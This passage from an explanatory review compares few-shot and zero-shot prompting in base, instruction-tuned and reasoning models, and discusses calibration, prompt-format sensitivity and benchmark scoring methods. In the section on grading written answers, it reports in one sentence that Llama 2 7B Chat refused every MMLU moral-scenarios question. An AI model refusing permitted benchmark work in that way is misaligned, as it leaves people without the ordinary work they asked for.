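The clearest stage-by-stage evidence is on a related problem, the tendency of post-trained models to repeat the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options, A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so its answer depended on the stated probabilities, but it always gave the likelier option. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts.

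Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed frequencies. Always answering A in the first test gives

½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.30

and a perfect match gives 0. Over five such tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52. Adding examples to the prompt reduced it only to 0.50, but when the researchers asked the model to write out the probabilities instead of choosing an answer, the distance was 0.03. The model therefore knew the target distribution, although its individual answers did not follow it. The same narrowing of outputs could account for much of the overconfidence that Sorensen and colleagues found.

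For OLMo 2, the average distance from the target rose throughout post-training:

| Training completed | Distance from target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | – |
| Supervised tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Supervised tuning accounts for about 40% of the total increase in distance, and DPO for slightly more. Preference training therefore seems to make the problem worse, though DPO is not strictly RLHF. The problem can also appear without RLHF. The distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe supervised tuning but no RLHF. It rose less, from 0.19 to 0.34, in Llama 3.1 8B, whose post-training Jang and colleagues describe as based on RLHF.

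More pretraining does not necessarily have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Jang and colleagues also added different amounts of the weight changes from OLMo 2's supervised stage to its base model, using the same prompt each time. The full change raised the distance to 0.317, and 1.25 times the change raised it to 0.410. This is good evidence that the supervised weight changes themselves cause part of the problem, regardless of the prompt format.

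The InstructGPT paper comes closest to directly testing RLHF's effect on few-shot performance, but its benchmarks mostly covered familiar abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension. Sorensen and colleagues tested less familiar ones, but they compared only base models and fully post-trained models, so the drop in steerability they found could come from supervised tuning, preference training or both.

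## Do examples still help current models?

Strong post-trained models now solve school and competition mathematics about as well with an instruction alone as with worked examples. Examples still help when they supply something the instruction leaves out, such as the boundary between two categories or a pattern that is hard to describe. Most published comparisons use models from 2024 and 2025, and only a few results cover models released in 2026.

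### Worked reasoning in the prompt

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which uses examples with written-out reasoning (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*). One of Wei's examples describes a grove of 15 trees that has 21 after a day's planting, and asks how many trees the workers planted. The sample answer states both numbers and subtracts 15 from 21 before giving 6. Given several such examples, models wrote out their own steps for new problems and did much better on multi-step ones. Soon afterwards, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that models would also reason in steps without examples if the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

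If r is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer y, then

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(y | prompt, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model could write. Worked examples can raise the probability of a correct answer just by getting the model to write some reasoning, but a short instruction can do that too. For a model that already reasons when told to, the examples earn their place only if they lead to better reasoning than it would otherwise write.

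### Mathematics problems and an extraction error

Cheng and colleagues tested whether examples still help post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 and Ministral 8B. They used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 school math problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and to box its final answer with a typesetting command, so the comparison measures what examples add to a good instruction.

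On GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts scored higher than all the others when the testing software read the answer from the box where the prompt had asked the model to put it. The software had originally taken the last number in each output instead, and prompts with examples from Jason Wei's paper had consistently beaten zero-shot prompts. If a model boxed 18 and then remarked that this covered all 7 days, software of this kind would record 7. The examples ended with "The answer is" or similar words and a number, so models that copied this ending were easier to mark.

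That first comparison slightly favours the zero-shot prompts, because the few-shot scores still came from the old software. But it shows the source of the original gap, and a further test supports the explanation. The researchers kept the old scoring and replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Blanking out the questions lowered accuracy, and blanking out the reasoning as well lowered it further. When they also removed the closing phrase, accuracy fell back to the original zero-shot level.

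They used the corrected software for the rest of their experiments. They chose eight examples per prompt, either at random or by methods that favoured long reasoning, similarity to the new problem, or variety. Accuracy mostly matched the zero-shot score or fell below it. Varying the number of examples from two to eight made little difference. On MATH, nearly every combination did worse than no examples. On GSM8K, a few did better, by about 0.2 points, or roughly three problems.

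To test whether the standard examples were too simple for these models, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally worked better than the standard examples, and six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 slightly above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most cases, though, the zero-shot prompt was still as good or better. R1's solutions contain a lot of checking and backtracking, but the models did not imitate this.

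Some weaker models did benefit from examples. Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B all improved clearly, and since the scoring no longer depended on format, their reasoning must have improved. Size does not explain which models benefited, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best with no examples even though it is less than a quarter the size of Llama 2 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

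### Do strong models ignore their examples?

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the examples to see how much their content mattered. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled the words or replaced every word. These changes hardly lowered the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models in most settings, and the researchers concluded that strong models tend to ignore examples and rely on the instruction.

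Their own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples. With eight examples, it got 92 of those right but 91 others wrong, for a total of 182 errors. The model always chose the most probable token, so if it had ignored the examples, it would have given the same answers both times. The examples evidently changed its reasoning on many problems without improving it on average. Almost any change to a prompt might do the same, which would also explain why damaged examples worked about as well as intact ones.

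The researchers also found that Qwen2.5 7B gave the examples low attention weights, meaning it drew relatively little information from their tokens when writing its answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because a few tokens with modest weights can still affect an output.

### When the answer has to be short

Examples can matter again when there is a limit on the length of the answer. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) allowed each model only 256 tokens for its reasoning and answer, and told it so in the prompt. They compared a zero-shot prompt with two kinds of examples. One prompt contained the two most similar problems from a collection. The other contained short examples that a second model had written for the problem at hand, after reinforcement learning that rewarded examples leading to correct, complete answers. These are the GSM8K scores for three post-trained models:

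| Model | Zero-shot | Two retrieved examples | Examples written for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.8 | 83.9 | 90.9 |

The two smaller models gained almost nothing, much as Cheng and colleagues would predict. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 11 to 18 points, but its zero-shot score was 11 points below that of the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. It probably scored lower because it wrote longer solutions and ran out of tokens, not because it is worse at school mathematics. The examples probably helped because the model copied their brevity. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the 14-billion-parameter model scored between 90% and 93% with or without examples of either kind.

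These examples would help a user with a strict length limit, but the result does not show that examples would help the same model if it had room to finish its answer.

### Base and post-trained models in 2026

A January 2026 comparison by Munjal and colleagues seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. It counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. Examples greatly improved the GSM8K scores of both the post-trained Llama 3 70B and the post-trained Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters. With eight examples, Kimi K2's score rose from about 68% to 95.8%, while its base version stayed near 98%. Munjal and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models more dependent on examples.

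The low zero-shot scores probably understate zero-shot ability. Llama 3.1 8B solved 86% of the same problems in a single attempt without examples, according to the error counts from Cheng and colleagues. The post-trained Llama 3 70B, a closely related model with nearly nine times as many parameters, should have solved more than the 58% it did in 20 attempts. Prompt wording or answer extraction is a more likely cause than a real dependence on examples, although the scores alone cannot confirm this.

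Their results for base models are more informative because they include the less familiar MedCalc, where a question may ask for a drug dose or risk score based on a patient's details.

| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, with examples | Gap | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, with examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | −3.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | −4.7 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 20.4 |
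| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | −1.5 | 70.1 | 79.1 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 4.6 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 79.0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | −1.0 | 76.2 | 89.4 | 13.2 |

On GSM8K, examples hurt performance as much as they helped, and most of the models had little room to improve. On MedCalc, they raised every score in the table by at least 9 points. A clinical score depends on conventions that a solved case can show, such as which formula to use and how to round.

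The table omits two models with about 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 and Llama 3, whose MedCalc scores fell by 15 to 17 points when the prompt included examples. Their zero-shot results are identical to two decimal places in six of the seven question categories. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

### Images and text

Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026), in *FEWMMBENCH*, tested 26 open models that accept images as well as text, with up to 9 billion parameters. The nine tasks include counting objects, judging where they are and working out the order of events. Each question has two to four possible answers. These are the average scores for three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with no examples and with four chosen at random:

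| Model | Base, zero-shot | Base, 4-shot | Gap | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, 4-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 18.4 | 62.2 | 43.8 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 36.2 | 79.1 | 42.9 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 4.2 |
| xGen-MM 4B | 15.8 | 38.4 | 22.6 | 70.0 | 68.8 | −1.2 |

The pattern is almost the same as in FLAN, where tuning raised the zero-shot score nearly to the base model's few-shot score. The questions had at most four options, so guessing would score at least 25%, and two of the base models scored below that. They must often have given no usable answer, and much of their gain from examples came from answering in the right form. With four examples, the base Qwen2-VL 7B did nearly as well as its tuned version, but xGen-MM remained 30 points behind.

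Of the 23 models that Dogan and colleagues list as instruction-tuned, 11 improved with four random examples, 11 got worse and one stayed the same. The changes ranged from −6.7 to +7.3 points, with an average of +0.4. They differed consistently between model families. All four tuned Qwen models improved, while both LLaVA models and both Phi models lost between 4 and 7 points. Because the overall average is a poor guide to any single model, someone using one of these models would have to test it.

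Choosing examples that resembled the new question gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Dogan and colleagues also report that adding written reasoning to the examples made every model worse, but in their detailed scores, ten of the 26 models improved when given four examples with reasoning. The change was less than a point in 20 models, and five lost more than a point.

### DeepSeek's advice for reasoning models

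Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before every answer because reinforcement learning has rewarded them for reaching correct results this way. They don't need examples to make them reason. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their model's performance. They advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples.

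They give no figures for this claim. The only test in their main results that used examples was DROP, where R1 scored 92.2 with three examples, but they report no zero-shot score for comparison. R1's training may offer an explanation, since the mathematics prompts in its reinforcement learning averaged 122 tokens, which leaves little room for solved examples. Longpre and colleagues found that a model tuned only on zero-shot prompts did worse on MMLU when the prompt included examples, and something similar could have happened to R1.

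*Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88% to 98% correctly with them, depending on the set of rules. Since R1 already had a perfect score, the test could not have shown examples helping it. Other models had room to improve, but most of them also did worse with examples. On one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67%.

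The opposite result comes from *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, in which Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce R1's way of reasoning. Across six mathematics tests, five worked examples beat the bare question in 26 of 30 comparisons. The table shows some of the scores for two of the models:

| Model and test | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With five worked examples |
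|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, GSM8K | 82.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| 32B, MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| 8B, MATH | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |

The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model are large, but its zero-shot answers were faulty. Without examples, it solved only 10% of the AIME problems, while Guo and colleagues report 79.8% for R1 itself. Ge and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait" that signal a change of mind, and found an average of 414 per AIME answer without examples and 2.6 with them. The model had probably been repeating itself without making progress, and the short solutions in the prompt led it to write short solutions too. Adding one harmless sentence to the prompt cut the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 36.7% to 3.3%, which also suggests an unstable set-up.

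These results show that examples can help a reasoning model whose output has gone wrong. They are weak evidence that examples would help a model that is working normally, and they do not refute DeepSeek's advice about R1.

### Labels and styles that are hard to describe

DeepSeek's word "consistently" is too strong, however, because examples helped R1 a great deal on another kind of task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30.

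A likely reason is that the five levels have no natural boundaries. It is hard to explain in an instruction how much praise separates level 4 from level 5 in this particular collection, but thirty labelled reviews can show it. A mathematics problem is different because its correct answer does not depend on anyone's labelling habits.

The shop that sorts customer messages could have the same difficulty. Its staff may have always filed "Where is my refund?" under returns if the customer has sent the goods back, and under billing if not. If the shop knows this rule, stating it in one sentence will probably help as much as giving several examples. If the staff sort by habit without having worked out the rule, the messages they have already sorted are the only description of it. The same applies to a house style that an editor recognises but cannot define. The limits on steerability matter in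 these cases because post-trained models can give too much weight to their usual answers to make full use of the examples.

### Graph tracking with GPT-6.1 Terra

The best recent evidence that examples can help a strong model with something new comes from a puzzle. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of 16 fruits on a four-by-four grid, which the model never sees. Each puzzle has three parts:

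1. A walk across the grid, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruit names. Each fruit is next to the one before it.
2. Six pairs of fruits. The second fruit in each pair is two places to the right of the first.
3. One more fruit, for which the model has to name the fruit two places to the right.

To solve the puzzle, the model must work out the layout from the walk and the direction from the pairs. The researchers call this prompt zero-shot, although the six pairs are solved examples. Their few-shot prompts also include up to 32 complete puzzles with answers. The fruits change places from one puzzle to the next, so the model cannot copy positions from an earlier grid.

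Accuracy rose with the number of solved puzzles in the prompt for all three Qwen3 base models studied most closely, and on all five grid shapes. This held even when the solved puzzles had different shapes from the new one. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored above 80% with 32 solved puzzles.

Part of the gain came from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, a fruit two places to the right of another is always in the right-hand half, and no answer appears twice, so the six pairs use 12 different fruits. The question uses a thirteenth, which leaves three possible answers. A model that learned only to avoid fruits already mentioned would be right a third of the time, compared with 1 in 16 for a random guess.

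Matsutani and colleagues measured the shortcut's effect by shuffling the walk in the final puzzle, which destroys the information about the layout but leaves elimination possible. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their gain came from elimination. Three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, did clearly worse. When these models chose one of the three remaining fruits, they were also right much more than a third of the time, and this share grew with the number of solved puzzles. They must have learned to use the walk as well.

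The researchers then looked for the layout inside open models. A simple calculation on a model's internal state could recover which fruits were neighbours, and it worked equally well with and without solved puzzles, so the models had already formed something like a map without the examples. When the researchers erased this information, the probability of the correct answer fell. They also erased an unrelated part of the state for comparison. The extra drop from erasing the map was larger with 16 solved puzzles than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The examples seem to have led the models to use the map.

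Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to normal use. The commercial models had to answer in at most 16 tokens, and GPT-6.1 Terra had its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it might have drawn the grid itself without any solved puzzles. The instruction was also just "Complete the pattern", with no mention that the fruits lay on a grid, so a fuller instruction could have replaced some of the examples. The same objection applied to GPT-3's word puzzles.

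Smaller open models also improved on three more practical tasks: choosing the next action on a website, finding legal moves in the board game Othello, and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The added examples came from other websites, games or rules. The ARC-AGI result is the least convincing because Matsutani and colleagues counted correct squares, and copying the input grid gets more than half of those right. They used this measure because the models solved very few puzzles completely.

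### How many examples?

The number of examples that helps varies widely between tasks. In mathematics, Ge and colleagues got the best results with a single worked example, and Cheng and colleagues saw no benefit beyond two. On the image tasks, eight examples were no better than four. On the Amazon reviews, R1 scored best with 30 examples and GPT-4o with 40. On the graph puzzles, accuracy was still rising between 8 and 32 examples, though more slowly than at first.

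This fits the different purposes examples serve. One solved problem is enough to show the form of an answer, and more examples of the same form add little. But when the boundary between categories is vague, each new example narrows down where it lies.

Even then, hundreds of examples do not always beat dozens. When Krazius and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on elementary mathematics, 300 examples helped less than 100 did. The difference was only 8 questions out of 200, so it may be chance, but the result gives no reason to pay to process another 200 examples with every request.

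### Deciding whether to add examples

Since results differ so much between models and tasks, the practical answer is to test. A short procedure is enough for most purposes:

1. **Write a complete zero-shot prompt.** State the task, the permitted answers and the output format. Run it on at least 100 real inputs with known answers, under the conditions of actual use, including any limit on length and the usual reasoning setting.
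2. **Read the errors.** Check first that the software has extracted the answers correctly. If the model misunderstood a rule that someone can state, add the rule to the instruction and test again.
3. **Add examples for a failure that remains.** If the model confuses two categories, choose cases near the boundary between them. Include every permitted answer, since Liu found that models strongly favour the labels they see in the examples. Keep these cases out of the test.
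4. **Measure again on the same inputs.** Count the answers that the examples corrected and the answers that they spoiled, as well as the overall score.

Suppose the shop tests 200 messages, and the examples correct 14 answers and spoil 4. If the examples made no difference to accuracy, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and 14 or more corrections would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The shop should probably keep the examples. If they corrected 11 answers and spoiled 7, the shop would need to test more messages to decide, because 11 or more corrections would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

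The test is worth repeating whenever the shop switches to a new model, because examples that helped Llama 2 with mathematics did not help Qwen2.5. Keeping unhelpful examples in the prompt only makes it more expensive to run.

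## How much of the gap comes from the way of testing?

On some tests, a large part of the gap comes from how researchers present the task and read the answers. Correcting GPT-3's bias towards particular labels cut its average gap on six classification tests from 26 points to 15. Reading one chat model's written answers instead of comparing probabilities raised a zero-shot score by 20 points. Many of the effects that researchers credit to post-training are smaller than this.

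### Two ways to score an answer

When a question lists four options, A to D, the testing software can compute the probability of each letter as the next token and take the most probable one as the model's answer. Lambert calls this log-likelihood scoring and notes that the software can also compare the probabilities of the full answers. Alternatively, the model writes a response and a program searches it for the answer, often by looking for a fixed phrase. Developers more often use probabilities for base models and written answers for post-trained ones.

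Probabilities suit a base model because the software always gets an answer, even if the model would have continued with another question. A post-trained model may be about to write "Sure" or repeat the word "Answer:". The probabilities of the four letters then describe a response that it was not going to give. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, scored zero-shot MMLU both ways, after telling the models to reply with a single letter:

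| Model | Score from first token | Score from written answer | Questions on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Gemma scores close to chance by one method and moderately well by the other. Mistral usually began its responses with the answer letter, so the method made little difference to its score.

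Grading written answers can also put a post-trained model at a disadvantage. InstructGPT probably lost points on DROP by answering in full sentences. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that Llama 2 7B Chat refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject when they graded what it wrote.

Unreadable answers can create a gap by themselves. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with either kind of prompt, but the grader cannot read 15% of its zero-shot answers and 2% of its few-shot answers. If unreadable answers are equally common among right and wrong solutions, the scores are

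zero-shot: 0.85 × 80% = 68%

few-shot: 0.98 × 80% = 78.4%

The gap is 10.4 points, although the examples did not improve problem solving. If post-training then reduces the share of unreadable answers to 2% for both prompts, the zero-shot score rises to 78.4% and the gap disappears, again with no change in problem solving.

Dividing each score by the share of readable answers gives back the 80%, but this correction can go wrong. The unreadable 15% might all be hard problems that the model would have got wrong anyway, and on which it rambled until it ran out of tokens. The zero-shot score would then already be 80%, and dividing by 0.85 would inflate it to 94%. The tester has to read some of the unreadable answers to know which case applies.

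### Five examples for base models, none for assistants

Few-shot tests became standard when models could do little more than continue a text. Lambert describes the number of examples as a design choice, usually three to eight but sometimes more. FLAN and T0 made zero-shot tests practical. After InstructGPT, testers increasingly graded written answers because that is closer to how people use an assistant. Reasoning models then made it normal to let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

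The older conventions survived for base models. One widely used leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, tested MMLU and GSM8K with 5 examples, HellaSwag with 10 and ARC with 25. A developer may therefore publish a 5-shot score for a base model and a zero-shot score for the assistant made from it. In the notation used for the gap, with a prime for scores after training, the difference between them is

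S′₀ − S₅ = (S′₀ − S₀) − (S₅ − S₀)

which is the improvement in the zero-shot score minus the base model's gap. FLAN shows how misleading this can be. Its zero-shot score on TriviaQA almost exactly matched LaMDA-PT's few-shot score, so this comparison would make a large zero-shot improvement look like none at all. If the scoring method changes as well, the comparison mixes three changes.

### Chat templates

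A chat template is a fixed layout that marks, usually with special tokens, where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. Post-training uses these markers throughout, but they may mean little or nothing to a base model, so testers normally give it plain text. The two models being compared then differ in prompt layout as well as in weights. Removing the template from the post-trained model's prompts makes the prompts identical, but it tests that model in a format it did not train on.

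Few-shot prompts also require a choice about how to format the examples. The shop that sorts customer messages could put its instruction, three sorted messages and the new one into a single user message. It could also enter each sorted message as an earlier user turn, with the category as the assistant's reply, so that the model seems to have answered three times already. Lambert's illustration of few-shot prompting includes a third format, a short plain-text conversation with "User" or "Assistant" before each line. This looks like a chat to a person, but it lacks the chat template's special tokens.

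Presenting the examples as earlier chat turns should encourage one-word replies, since every previous reply is one word. If the examples are in a single block of text, the model may treat them as material to discuss. The effect will vary between models, so a few-shot score for an assistant is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how the examples were laid out.

### The order of the examples

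In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 possible orders of four labelled film reviews in prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on new reviews and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest, so an order that works for one model may fail with another. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points on a test of whether sentences are subjective.

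Most of the bad example orders made the model give one label far too often. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced this to three biases in GPT-3, which favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, a small GPT-3 model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

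### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the new input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". They then divided each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input:

corrected score(label) = P(label | examples, x) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

With two film reviews as examples, the model gave "N/A" a probability of 0.618 of being positive. If it then gives a new review a probability of 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities corrects the scores to 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10. The answer changes to negative because the model rated the review less positive than "N/A".

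The method also works with zero-shot prompts, so it shows how much of the gap came from these biases. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model. The gaps and their averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Zero-shot | 8-shot | Gap | Zero-shot, calibrated | 8-shot, calibrated | Gap, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 43.9 | 79.1 | 35.2 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 10.4 |
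| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 22.0 | 82.3 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 86.9 | 27.2 |
| CB (inference, three labels) | 30.4 | 59.6 | 29.2 | 48.2 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6 | 95.6 | 24.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 19.5 |
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 57.8 | 66.2 | 8.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 7.7 |
| TREC (types of question) | 47.4 | 45.6 | −1.8 | 57.4 | 66.9 | 9.5 |
| Average gap | | | 25.9 | | | 15.2 |

Calibration removed about 40% of the average gap. On AG News, it raised the zero-shot score by 30 points, so GPT-3 could evidently separate the topics much better than its original score indicated. On TREC, calibration widened the gap, because bias had masked a benefit from the examples. On a test of factual recall, where the answer could be any word, the gap fell only from 40.3 to 33.5 points.

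The correction is imperfect. Lu and colleagues found that calibrated scores still varied a lot with the order of the examples. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that "N/A" pushed the open model GPT-J slightly towards "positive", while random English words did not. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a different problem in tasks with two sentences. With "N/A" in both places, the sentences match, so a model may well predict that one follows from the other.

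### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Prompt formatting alone can change a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering in few-shot prompts, keeping the examples and their order fixed. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest for Llama 2 13B was 76. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 and the largest 56. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

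The difference between the best and worst format grows as testers try more formats, and it is larger than the variation a typical user would see. But it shows how far a tester could move a result, even by accident. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points with one format, a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points in 14% of cases. A gap of a few points measured with a single format is therefore weak evidence that examples help.

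### More recent measurements

Variation from the choice and order of examples looks smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models, at 2.3 for reordering and 2.0 for changing the examples. The prompts contained at least eight examples and the tests were mostly different from those used in 2021, which may explain part of the smaller variation.

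In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) concluded that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. They tested seven post-trained models with 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. When answers on ARC were scored by option probabilities, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompt versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

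A language model isn't always needed to judge the answers. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a model judge's scores shift with small changes to its prompt, such as the order of the scoring rubric. These shifts should matter less when the judge only compares an answer with a known solution, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same ARC results from a second judge.

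Prompt wording affected individual answers even though the averages were stable. Human graders checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 27% of them at least one prompt version changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the figure was 48%. Corrections and new errors must have largely cancelled out.

### Training on test-like tasks

Training can also prepare a model for the form of a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training, but not training on the test questions themselves. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7, for instance, put instruction data into pretraining, so some "base models" have seen more than ordinary text.

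The researchers tested 56 base models with five examples per prompt and fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the amount below which models score no better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score for the same amount of computation. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

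To correct for unequal preparation, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. They also measured how far newer models had raised the best accuracy at each level of computation since November 2023. The correction reduced this apparent progress to about a sixth.

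Two further experiments support their explanation. Fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data gave them a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the other older models, similar to the newer models' lead. This lead disappeared when all the older models received the same training. The question format also mattered. On ARC, the newer models had almost no lead when the software compared the probabilities of full answers, but led by 12 points when the prompt listed the options by letter. Much of their advantage on such tests seems to come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

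Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction takes extra computation and that suitable data may not exist for a task. It is also unsuitable for measuring the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores, because fine-tuning on a task can teach the model much of what it would have learned from the examples. Their results matter here mainly because they show that if pretraining already included questions and answers, the base model's zero-shot score may be high, and later instruction tuning will seem to add little.

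### What a fair test would look like

To test fairly how RLHF affects the gap, researchers need to score the same model just before and just after RLHF, using zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the same questions. Both prompts should contain the same full instruction and differ only in whether they include examples.

One prompt wording is not enough to measure how tuning changes the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance. The change is calculated from four scores, zero-shot and few-shot before and after tuning. If wording and choice of examples give each score an independent standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the change is 2 × √4 = 4 points, so an apparent change of 5 points would be unconvincing. Averaging over ten wordings, with different examples and orders, reduces the 4 points to about 1.3. A researcher who prefers to pick the best prompt should put equal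 effort into the zero-shot and few-shot versions, and choose using questions separate from the test set. Li and colleagues found that about 250 questions were enough to choose a good order of examples, although the best order for GSM8K was no better than a random one on MATH.

Where the task allows it, it is worth scoring both written answers and option probabilities, and counting unreadable answers and refusals. If the gap shrinks for written answers but stays the same for option probabilities, the training stage has probably changed how the model presents its answers more than how well it does the task. The researcher should also test the assistant with the examples given as earlier turns and as plain text.

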